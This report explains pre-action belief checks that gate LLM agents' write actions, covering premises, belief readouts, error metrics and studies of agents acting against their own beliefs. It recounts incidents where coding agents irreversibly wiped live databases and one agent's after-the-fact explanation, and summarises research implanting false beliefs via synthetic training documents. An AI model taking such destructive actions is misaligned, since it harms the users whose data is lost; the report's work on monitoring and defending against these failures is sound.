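# Checking a language model agent's beliefs before it acts

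## What is a pre-action belief check?

A pre-action belief check is a safeguard for language model agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks through software tools. Just before an agent changes something, the check estimates what the agent takes to be true, compares this with evidence, and holds the action back if it depends on a claim that turns out to be false. The check is aimed mainly at honest mistakes, such as paying the wrong people or deleting the wrong records because the agent has a fact wrong.

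*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the attendees. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list on the invitation, but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. Although everything it looked up was correct, it bills someone who was not there.

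### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation, describes the loop that turns this text into action. An application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool's name and arguments. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call.

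The model proposes actions but never runs them itself, so a gate can be placed between proposal and execution. A gate is a step that lets an action through, blocks it, or sends it back to the model or on to a person.

A read action only fetches information, such as an account balance. A write action changes the environment, such as by making a payment, editing a file or deleting a record. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a gate for language model agents, singles out writes because they are typically irreversible and largely determine whether the task succeeds. It lets reads run freely and uses its own reads to gather evidence.

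A gate at this point can ensure that an agent verifies something before it acts. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a hard rule that blocks every write to the environment until the agent has logged a successful verification. None of 467 writes skipped this step, compared with 4.3% when the rule was absent, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The rule doesn't ensure that the agent verified the right thing.

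### An invented example: the migration

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to run a database migration, a script that changes a database's structure. The script merges two customer tables and deletes the old ones. At the start of the session, the agent read a configuration file that named a test copy as the database to use, which developers are free to damage. It also saw a schedule that listed a nightly backup. It now proposes calling the tool `run_command` with the argument `migrate --apply`. But a colleague has since switched the connection to the live database, and last night's backup stopped halfway.

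A premise is a factual claim that must hold for the proposed action to have its intended effect. The migration has at least four:

- The connection leads to the test copy and not to the live database.
- A complete, recent backup exists, in a place that the migration cannot reach.
- The script is the version that the user has in mind.
- No other program still needs the old tables.

A similar case occurred in July 2026, if a developer's post on Reddit is accurate. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells it for a Russian security site. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 ran a command in the database tool Prisma and gave the live database's address as that of the "shadow" database, a disposable database that Prisma empties before replaying migrations. The command reset all 22 tables, but the developer could recover most of the data.

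The wording of the backup premise is partly based on another accident. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a firm that serves car rental businesses, with a single call to the hosting provider. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and the call deleted both. "A backup exists" was true until the agent made that call.

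### The steps of the check

The check has five steps: detect that the proposed call is a write, name its premises, read the agent's belief in each, compare those beliefs with evidence, and pass, block, revise or escalate the call.

Writes are easy to detect when tools have good descriptions. For AppWorld, a test environment of simulated everyday apps, Jiang and colleagues classify operations by the type of web request and count any that posts, replaces or deletes data as a write. In other environments, a language model classifies each operation once from its description. Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive, and by default treats an unlabeled tool as potentially destructive. However, the labels are only hints, and a provider can mislabel a tool. Each label also covers a whole tool,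 even though a tool like `run_command` can be used to list a folder or erase a disk. The Prisma command in Antipov's story was `migrate diff`, whose name suggests a harmless comparison, but one of its arguments made it dangerous.

For the naming of premises, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, offer a compact formalism. Let *a* be the proposed action, *s* the current state of the environment, and φ(*a*) the set of claims that the action implicitly assumes. A probe function ψ(*p*, *s*) returns whether claim *p* is true in that state. The violated premises are then

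H(*a*, *s*) = { *p* ∈ φ(*a*) : ψ(*p*, *s*) = false },

and the call is defective if this set has any members. Everything hangs on what goes into φ(*a*). StateMirror, a checker for coding agents, fills it by parsing the command and the code, which yields claims such as "this file exists" or "this module can be imported". The migration satisfies every claim of that kind, because the live database has the same tables as the test copy. H comes out empty and the live tables disappear.

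Widening φ(*a*) creates the opposite problem, because any action presupposes endlessly many facts. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) defines a claim as critical for an action if flipping its truth value, with the instruction and the rules held fixed, would change the right decision among allow, ask and block. In the migration example, whether one premise is critical can depend on another. A missing backup hardly matters if the database is a test copy, but if it is live, the missing backup may change the right decision from "ask the user" to "block".

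The gate next has to estimate what the agent believes, because the text of a tool call often doesn't show the premise behind it. For example, `migrate --apply` looks the same whether the agent means to change the test copy or the live database. The usual agent doesn't keep a list of its beliefs either. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) explains that the common design collects all past actions and results in one long history, and the model works out the present situation from that history each time without writing it down. A gate therefore needs a readout, which is any method of estimating a belief, and a readout can come from three sources.

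A **report** is the model's answer when someone asks it directly what it believes. In *Agent-BRACE* (2026), the agent's loop includes a step where the model writes down what it knows about its situation and how confident it is, separately from any plan.

A **reasoning trace**, or chain of thought, is text that a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. A person or a second model can search it for a premise, such as "this is only the test copy."

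Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). In this report, a probe is a small classifier that is trained on activations and can estimate from them whether the model treats a statement as true.

The check is meant to identify the operative belief, the information state that actually shapes the agent's choice of action, whether or not the agent states it. A readout can miss this belief. Suppose an earlier command had printed the name of the live server. When asked about the connection, the agent might look back and answer correctly, even though it had proposed the migration as if it were connected to the test copy. The agent would have failed to use a true belief, so correcting its facts would not help. Reports after the event are even less reliable. When the founder of PocketOS asked the agent why it had deleted the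 data, its answer, quoted by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, included the words "I guessed instead of verifying". The model wrote that after seeing the damage, so it is poor evidence of what shaped the call.

The gate can check the premises against a fresh query to the server, a log of the backup job, or something already in the agent's history. It passes the action if the evidence supports the premises and blocks it if the evidence contradicts one, usually with a chance to revise. Jiang and colleagues, for example, add the conflicting evidence to the agent's context and have the model propose again. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate, JevAct, that allows two revisions of a write and then commits the next proposal unchecked, so that the agent never gets stuck. The feedback after the second objection does direct the agent to talk to the user instead, but committing an unchecked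 write is a bad last resort for a live database.

A premise that cannot be confirmed or refuted is harder to handle. StateMirror lets it pass and records the uncertainty. Oh and colleagues also let an action run when a suspicion remains open, arguing that such suspicions typically concern things that only execution can reveal. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter gate, which allows an action only when there is evidence for every required premise. If the evidence is incomplete and the action is reversible, the fallback is to ask. With an unreadable backup log, a migration would run under the first two designs but not under Zhang and colleagues' gate.

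Escalation means handing the decision to a person, and people are often poor reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through sessions where one permission prompt had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. Still, if a gate escalates often, its users will get into the habit of clicking "approve".

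### Permission, syntax and intent

Other gates stand at the same point in the loop and examine something else. The migration would pass most of them.

A permission check determines whether the agent is allowed to take an action. The company has authorised the agent to run migrations, so the migration would pass. Permission checks and belief checks can overlap, though. Anthropic's classifier mainly guards against destructive and unauthorised actions, but before a command that could discard unsaved work, it receives the current state of the code repository, which is evidence about the premise that nothing valuable will be lost.

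A syntax check tests whether the call is well formed. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) parses shell commands with the shell's own parser, checks whether the program exists, and compares the options with the program's help text. `migrate --apply` would pass all three checks. A checklist in *Prefix Executability* (2026) likewise puts valid tool names and arguments under one heading, and preconditions and consistency with the current state under others.

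An intent check tests whether the action serves what the user wants. One of the checks in *Think Before You Act* has a separate model estimate the probability that the user requested a change or that a tool error requires it, and flags the change if that probability is 5% or less. The user did request the migration, so this check would probably allow it even if the agent were wrong about which database it was on. Conversely, a belief check would find no false belief in an agent that intended sabotage and knew it was on the live database.

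### Why check before the action?

For many mistakes, checking after the agent acts is enough. Shan and colleagues examined thousands of calls in which coding agents referred to files, modules or options that did not exist. Such calls tend to produce an error message, and when the agent recovered, it took a median of three more steps. This wastes time and computing, but the error message reveals the mistake without a separate check.

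This fails when the action is irreversible. A test run after the migration would show that tables were missing but could not restore them. Oh and colleagues make the same point about Devil's Advocate, an earlier system that recovers from errors by backtracking and so relies on actions being reversible.

It also fails when nothing looks wrong. Althoubi sorts outcomes into success, clean failure (the action does not take effect and the agent learns of it) and silent failure (the action takes effect on the wrong target without any signal). In experiments on code edits, when an edit identified its target by line number and the file had since shifted by one line, 99.1% of files were silently corrupted. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never changed the wrong text, as long as the program applying them refused ambiguous matches. If the program could not find the quoted text, the edit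 failed with an error that the agent could act on. The migration would be a silent failure, because it would report success, and if the agent then looked at the tables, it would find them merged, as it expected.

But a check can also block sound actions. Althoubi treats these false alarms as recoverable because the agent can try again. This seems right for a migration that can wait ten minutes, but less so for a payment due today.

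### Measuring the errors

Suppose a gate gives each proposed write a suspicion score, and investigators later determine which writes were based on a false premise. The counts below are invented.

| Suspicion score | Writes on a false premise | Sound writes |
|---|---|---|
| High | 24 | 48 |
| Medium | 12 | 192 |
| Low | 4 | 720 |
| Total | 40 | 960 |

The miss rate is the share of actions based on false premises that the gate lets through. The false-block rate is the share of sound actions that it blocks. If the gate blocks only writes with high scores, it misses 16 of 40 bad writes (a 40% miss rate) and blocks 48 of 960 sound ones (a 5% false-block rate). If it also blocks writes with medium scores, the miss rate falls to 10% and the false-block rate rises to 25%. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) makes this choice by setting a single threshold. A model estimates the probability that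 an action should not run now, and the gate blocks the action if that probability reaches the threshold.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate bad cases from good ones, independent of any threshold. It is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the table, a bad write scores higher than a sound one in 79.5% of all possible pairs and ties in 16.5%, so the AUROC is 0.795 + 0.0825, or about 0.88. A check with this AUROC could miss 40% of the bad writes or 10%, depending on the threshold.

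Published figures often need converting into miss rates and false-block rates. Recall is the share of bad cases caught, so the miss rate is one minus recall. Althoubi's command checker catches 95.8% of invalid commands at a false-positive rate of 10.0%. If every flag leads to a block, its miss rate is 4.2% and its false-block rate is 10.0%. The 89% for Anthropic's classifier is a miss rate of 11% on dangerous commands. That comparison gives no false-block rate, so the miss rate is hard to interpret, since a gate that blocked every command would have a miss rate of zero.

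## When does a readout show the belief an agent acts on?

An agent's own report, its reasoning trace and a probe can each indicate which database the agent thinks it is connected to. Showing that the agent also acts on that belief requires a separate test.

### Four criteria for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal state of a language model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them, the more it helps to think of the state as a belief.

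Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. Even a readout meant to find mistakes needs to be accurate in this sense, because if it fails on questions the model can obviously answer, nobody should trust it on the others. Accuracy alone is not enough, because on any usable set of test statements other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. The computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe that did well on statements without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

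Coherence means that a model's beliefs fit together and stay the same when statements are reworded. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" add up to one. Coherence is also too weak a test on its own, because a readout that tracks "most Westerners believe this" is almost as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".

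Uniformity means that the same readout works across subjects, for instance on the locations of cities and on the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit some evidence against it. In earlier work by other researchers, the pattern that separated true from false differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. They treat uniformity as a practical requirement. A gate that checks only database commands could work with less uniformity, but its builders would have to test the readout again before using it on payments.

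Use means that the model relies on the state when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain, and recommends the umbrella. A researcher then edits the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry", pushing them toward "false" along the truth direction, which is the direction in activation space that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. If the model switches to the newspaper, it was relying on the edited state. A researcher could test the migration agent the same way, by editing "this is the test copy" toward "false" and checking whether the agent still proposes `migrate --apply`.

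Use is the most important criterion for a gate, because the gate needs to check the belief the agent acts on. It is also the hardest criterion to test. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model's behaviour depends on more than its beliefs, so there is often no single change in behaviour to look for.

### Why decodable is weaker than used

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. A model computes many things to produce its next token, and a probe can pick up any of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, explains that later layers may never use the property a probe has found. A probe that is flexible enough can also score well by exploiting noise when the property isn't there.

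In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a truth probe detects in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, with what affects the model's answers. The model read factual statements and replied "True" or "False" under an instruction to answer deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

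The researchers then removed features to see whether the model's answers changed. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading almost five times as much as removing the shared ones. Some of the contrast in flipped answers comes from the selection method, since the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The gap also shrank when they ranked features on one half of the data and tested on the other, with 12.2% of answers flipped for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. Still, much of what this probe reads seems to have little to do with what the model answers.

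A model can also use information that a probe fails to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations for the objects changed the answer, although probes found little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' activations, but swapping them no longer changed the answer. So if a probe for "live database" finds nothing, the agent may still be using that information.

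Researchers can test whether a model acts on the beliefs it reports by looking only at its behaviour. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turn the criterion into two conditions. A reported probability should contain everything relevant to the decision that the model knows about the question, and the model's choices should shift in a consistent direction as the probability rises. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 50% risk of heart disease but diagnoses only one of them. If the patients it diagnoses in such cases turn out to be ill more often than those it doesn't, its choices reflect information that its reports left out.

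The researchers asked models for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two reasoning settings of GPT-5 on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, though the failure was small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek. For those models, adding the model's decision to its report reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% to 6% on average, compared with 15% for Llama. Only one of the 16 combinations clearly violated the second condition. Passing both conditions would not prove that a report is the model's real belief, because a model that misreports skilfully could also pass.

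Newer models' stated beliefs predict their behaviour better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of a model's answers to infer its degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions scored 0.8 to 0.95 on a generalised form of AUROC. For the best of these models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers.

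This supports gates that simply ask the agent what it believes. But the test used one-off decisions with all the evidence in a single prompt, whereas an agent may have already received dozens of tool results. Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times and state a probability each time. Differences in the reasoning text accounted for about half of the variation in those probabilities. A gate should therefore question the agent with the same context and reasoning that led to the tool call, because a fresh copy of the model may hold a different belief.

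### Three agents, one command

Suppose the connection leads to the live database, and an agent proposes `migrate --apply`. It could be in any of three states.

The agent may sincerely but wrongly believe it is working on the test copy because it has seen only the outdated configuration file. Its report, reasoning trace and activations would then all faithfully show that belief. The gate can use them to identify which claim to check, but not to detect that the claim is false.

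Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, deliberately created beliefs like this. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as established fact, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used such claims in practical tasks, and mostly kept them even when warned in a prompt that its training had included something false. Ordinary truth probes, trained on statements already known to be true or false, usually classed the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false.

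The exceptions were mostly blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity. The researchers also trained a stricter probe, on a smaller model, to tell implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's training data ended. In a test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning traces barely reduced belief in the implanted claims.

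Agents usually pick up false premises from their context rather than from training, which could affect whether a readout shows the belief they act on. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into associated words, to measure how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact. After they trained the model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of the prompt, this difference disappeared, even for facts not in the training data.

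A model's activations may show that a premise in its context conflicts with what it already knows, but some readouts miss this. Slocum and colleagues' ordinary truth probes often scored falsehoods from a prompt as true. In the migration, such a signal would probably not help at all, because nothing in the model's training contradicts "this connection leads to the test copy". Only outside evidence, such as a query that returns the server's name, can expose the error.

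Alternatively, the agent may have seen the live server's name and proposed the migration anyway.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, produced this failure in miniature. Their prompts assigned values to named keys, continued with hundreds of tokens of filler, and then asked for one of the values. With 256 tokens of filler, the small model Qwen2.5-3B often chose a wrong value. On those trials a probe on its final layer recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The researchers define a routing efficiency

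η = *I*(*V*; *Y*) / *I*(*V*; *H*),

where *V* is the correct value, *H* the model's internal state and *Y* its answer, and *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An efficiency near zero means that the information is available but hardly reaches the answer. The remedy was to repeat the correct assignment closer to the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised the score from 0 of 400 to 399 of 400.

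Much stronger models also fail to act well on correct beliefs. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had agents manage the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. The agents had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port, from noisy signs, and to give a written reason for every order. The four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5) identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week. Yet two of them did worse overall than a simple ordering rule that ignores the signs.

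In the scenarios with long-lasting problems, the agents still ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks they diagnosed correctly. These figures somewhat overstate the failure, because a problem bad enough to notice also strains the stock. The two weakest models ran out least often in the weeks they had diagnosed. They seem to have spent more on protection than it was worth, so a correct belief can lead to overreaction as well as inaction.

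Reasoning may narrow the gap between what a model recognises and what it does. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models that recognise that a task needs a tool go on to call it. It reports the share of cases where a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. This difference was 42.58 percentage points for one large Qwen3 model and 1.96 for its reasoning version.

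If a gate checks such an agent's report only against the evidence, it will let the migration run, because both indicate the live database. The gate also has to compare the report with what the action presupposes. The migration presupposes the test copy, while the agent reports the live database, and this mismatch is reason enough to block the migration even without outside evidence. Repeating the server's name just before the agent proposes its next action may help correct it, as in Karim and colleagues' experiment.

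Finally, the agent may be unsure. Perhaps the configuration file named the test copy, but the agent has also read a message about someone changing the connection. A readout that gives a probability is useful here, because the gate can respond to a probability of 60% by querying the server or asking the user.

Agents often don't stop by themselves when they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) paired tasks that an agent should carry out with variants where it should abstain. No model handled both tasks correctly in more than 60% of pairs, and on average agents were 21 percentage points better at acting than at abstaining. They found missing information about 1.5 times harder to detect than a missing tool capability. These results don't show whether the agents were unsure and went ahead or never noticed a problem, and a readout of uncertainty would help only if they were unsure.

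### The belief-action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far an agent's actions depart from its beliefs. They used a grid world, a small maze written out as text, in which the agent has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The maze is nine cells by nine, with 39 walkable cells and 142 possible states, each a combination of the agent's position and the status of the key and door. At each step the agent sees the whole current grid and whether it holds the key, but none of its earlier moves. It reasons and then chooses left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts by gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

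The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs with probes for its position, the key and the door. They applied the probes to the last three tokens of the prompt and again to the last three of the reasoning. Separately, they asked the model questions such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. They kept the answers out of the main calculation because a separate question may bring up information the model didn't use in its decision.

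To judge whether an action fits a belief, one also has to know the agent's goal. The researchers inferred the goal from the agent's choices using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for state values that would make the observed actions sensible.

Let *q*(*s*) be the probability that the decoded belief gives to state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the inferred value of the state that action *a* leads to from *s*. E stands for the average over states, weighted by *q*. For the action *a* that the agent takes, the study defines

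*R* = max_b E[*Q*(*s*, *b*)] − E[*Q*(*s*, *a*)]

*I* = E[max_b *Q*(*s*, *b*)] − max_b E[*Q*(*s*, *b*)],

where max_b picks the best available action. *R* is the belief-action gap: how much worse the chosen action is than the best one given the agent's own belief. This *I*, unlike the one in the routing formula, is the value of information: how much the agent could expect to gain by learning the true state before choosing. Their sum, Δ = *R* + *I*, is the expected regret.

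The migration can serve as a worked example, with invented values. Running it is worth 10 on the test copy and −90 on the live database. Asking the user first is worth 6 either way. An agent that is 80% sure of the test copy can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−90) = −10 from running the migration, and 6 from asking. If it could learn the truth first, it would run the migration on the test copy and ask on the live database, for an expected 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. If it simply runs the migration, *R* is 6 − (−10) = 16 and *I* is 9.2 − 6 = 3.2. The same calculation for all three agents, each of which runs the migration, gives:

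| State of the agent | Belief in "test copy" | *R* | *I* | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere false belief | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsure | 80% | 16 | 3.2 | 19.2 |
| Right belief, not used | 0% | 96 | 0 | 96 |

The agent with the sincere false belief has zero regret when it deletes the live tables, because *R* and *I* compare its action only with its belief.

### What reasoning changed

Okcu and colleagues compared the action that the model chose after reasoning with the one it gave when they forced an immediate answer. These are the averages over all 3,194 decisions:

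| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap *R* | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information *I* | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the agent's actions fitted the decoded beliefs better, but those beliefs became less accurate. On states not used to train the probes, accuracy fell from 100% to 89.5% for the key and from 100% to 88.6% for the door. The position probe identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with 2.6% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the actions did not improve simply because of a more accurate representation of the maze.

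The fall in *R* calls for caution. When a belief spreads over many states, the expected values of different actions tend to move closer together, which shrinks *R* whatever the agent does. This fits the study's subsets, where *R* was smaller when the decoded beliefs were more spread out, both before and after reasoning. On states held out from fitting, the inferred values also predicted only 29.2% of the agent's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The readout itself may cause part of the spread, since the last words of a reasoning trace may be more about the chosen move than about the maze.

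Other results suggest more directly that the agent leaves information unused. In a related maze with four rooms, the researchers trained the same kind of value model on the agent's own moves and then on the best moves. It predicted 45.4% of the agent's moves and 96.0% of the best moves, so the activations supported much better choices than the agent made. The researchers also examined three cases in which the agent walked into a wall, too few to show how common this is. In all three, the agent had correctly stated that the way was blocked.

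### When the choice settles

The researchers stopped the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move, so they could follow each decision as it formed. The commitment point is the place in a reasoning trace after which the preferred move no longer changes. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point was 49% of the way through the trace. The probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter, and the preferred move switched six times on average before settling.

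Among the 753 decisions where the text contained a clear conclusion, the preference had almost always settled before that conclusion appeared, by a median of 523 tokens. Reasoning models also commit early on some exam questions. Much of what an agent writes may therefore come after its choice has settled, and a premise that appears only in that later text gives a gate doubtful evidence of what the choice was based on.

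When the agent's preferred action changed, the accuracy of its reported facts rarely changed too. The researchers repeatedly asked six questions about walls, the key and the door during 46 decisions. The preferred action changed 682 times, but any of the six answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of those cases (2.1%). When the preference switched from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct in 66 of 161 cases.

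But these questions cover only facts visible to the model, and finding a way through a maze is mostly planning. The agent could change its planned route without changing its beliefs about any wall. If a tool result showed that the connection led to the live database, the agent's belief and action would be more likely to change together.

Okcu and colleagues also found the reports somewhat useful for predicting when a good preference would turn bad within the next three sentences. Adding the reports to a predictor based on the model's behaviour raised its score for ranking the risky moments (the area under the precision-recall curve) from 0.273 to 0.334. Random ranking would score 0.066.

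### Editing the text and editing the activations

The study's last experiments directly tested what the model acts on. The model received one maze position together with the beginning of its reasoning from another position, where it had chosen a different move. It tended to follow the borrowed reasoning. The move from that reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move for the actual position.

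Adding one sentence stating that the second-favourite move was correct always made the model switch if the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7. At 0.95 or above, the model still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

Editing activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, from which they could predict quite well how decided the model was. Pushing these activations toward a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of the same size. Replacing a small part of the activations with those from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing all of them at one layer did so in 20.8% of cases. The researchers note that the information at these tokens may still play a role, since they tried only some layers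 and kinds of edit.

This is some reason for a gate to check the text. If the gate finds a false premise, adding a correction to the agent's context may well change the next proposal. This sensitivity is also a danger, because the model followed text that recommended a worse move too. The added sentences named a move, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bare fact, such as the server's name, would redirect the agent as reliably.

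These findings are hard to apply to agents at work, mainly because of the maze used to test them. The test covers one small layout and one small model, with four possible actions whose effects are always the same. More importantly, the agent receives a complete and current picture of the maze at every step, so it can't form a stale belief that only outside evidence can expose, like the one that endangers the live database.

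## Can the agent be asked what it believes?

Asking the agent is the simplest readout of its beliefs. It needs no access to the model's activations, and the question can be about the specific premise that matters. Before `migrate --apply` runs, for example, a gate can prompt the agent with "Does the current connection lead to the test copy?" How useful the answer is depends on where the gate inserts the question, how the question is worded and what form of answer the gate accepts.

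### Ways of asking

The most direct way to ask is to add the question to the agent's running context as another user message. The agent then answers with access to everything it has read and written. But the question and answer stay in the context and can change what the agent does next, so the gate no longer shows what the agent would have done without being asked.

Asking the question in a copy of the conversation avoids this problem. The gate pauses the agent after it proposes the call, copies the whole conversation, asks its question in the copy, records the answer and deletes the copy. The original agent never sees the question. Yamin and colleagues also kept beliefs and decisions in separate contexts. They point out that experiments on people can't do this, and that stating a belief can alter a person's later choices.

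The gate can also read token probabilities. It offers a few fixed answers, such as "yes" and "no", and checks how likely the model is to produce each one next. This reveals doubt that a one-word answer hides, since an agent at 55% for "yes" and one at 99% will usually both answer "yes". However, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) notes that most commercial model services don't provide these probabilities.

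Stated confidence can be used with any model. The gate prompts the model for a number from 0 to 100, or a phrase such as "very high", and needs only one answer. Matsnev argues that this kind of prompting is the only practical method for agents built on commercial services.

Repeated sampling means asking many copies of the agent the same question and counting their answers. If 16 of 20 copies answer "yes", the estimate is 80%, but with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Checking the migration's four premises this way would take 80 answers before the agent ran any commands.

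### From answers to a belief score

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a study of agents that try to persuade one another, turns token probabilities into a single score. After each round of messages, the researchers asked every agent the same question with seven possible answers. If *p*ₖ is the probability of answer *k*, the score is

*b* = Σₖ *p*ₖ (*k* − 1) / 6,

which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the gate asks the migration agent whether it is connected to the test copy, with answers from 1 ("certainly not") to 7 ("certainly"). The model gives 50% to answer 7, 20% to answer 6, and 10% each to answers 5, 4 and 2. The score is then (0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) / 6 = 0.8.

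Some questions draw a "yes" whatever the facts are. *Seeing Isn't Believing* corrects for this by asking the same question with an empty history and subtracting the result. For a history *h* and a yes-or-no question *q*, the corrected score is equivalent to

β(*h*, *q*) = ln [*P*(yes | *h*, *q*) / *P*(no | *h*, *q*)] − ln [*P*(yes | ∅, *q*) / *P*(no | ∅, *q*)],

where ∅ is the empty history. A positive score leans toward "yes". If the migration agent gives "yes" 90% with its full history and 60% with none, β = ln 9 − ln 1.5 = ln 6, or about 1.8. Converted back into a probability, this is 86% instead of 90%. The correction assumes that the wording pushes the answer equally hard in both cases, which may not be true.

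The earlier regret example assigned a value of 10 to running the migration on the test copy, −90 to running it on the live database and 6 to asking the user. With those values, running the migration is better than asking only if the probability of being on the test copy is above 96%. A gate should therefore ask the user at a score of 80%, 86% or 90%.

### Agents that hold on to old beliefs

*Seeing Isn't Believing* used its score to study why agents ignore what they have just seen. Its agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. An agent might see a knife on a table, write that it still needed to find a knife, and go looking for one.

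The researchers collected 100 cases of such neglect and asked about the overlooked fact at three moments: before the agent's last action, after the action but before its result, and after the result. Before acting, the agents leaned toward neither the right answer nor the wrong one. After acting, they leaned strongly toward a wrong answer, and seeing the result changed their answers only slightly. The researchers call this belief inertia. When they cut the history to the last two turns, 95% of the cases still showed inertia, so an overcrowded context was not the main cause.

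The migration agent could fail in the same way. If it had just run a command to switch to the test copy, it might still believe the switch had worked even though the reply named the live server.

The agents' answers to a simple question predicted quite well what they wrote next. The researchers checked this in 100 sampled cases by comparing each answer with the agent's next thought. The answer had been "no" in 96% of the cases where the thought implied "no", and "yes" in 92% of the cases where it implied "yes".

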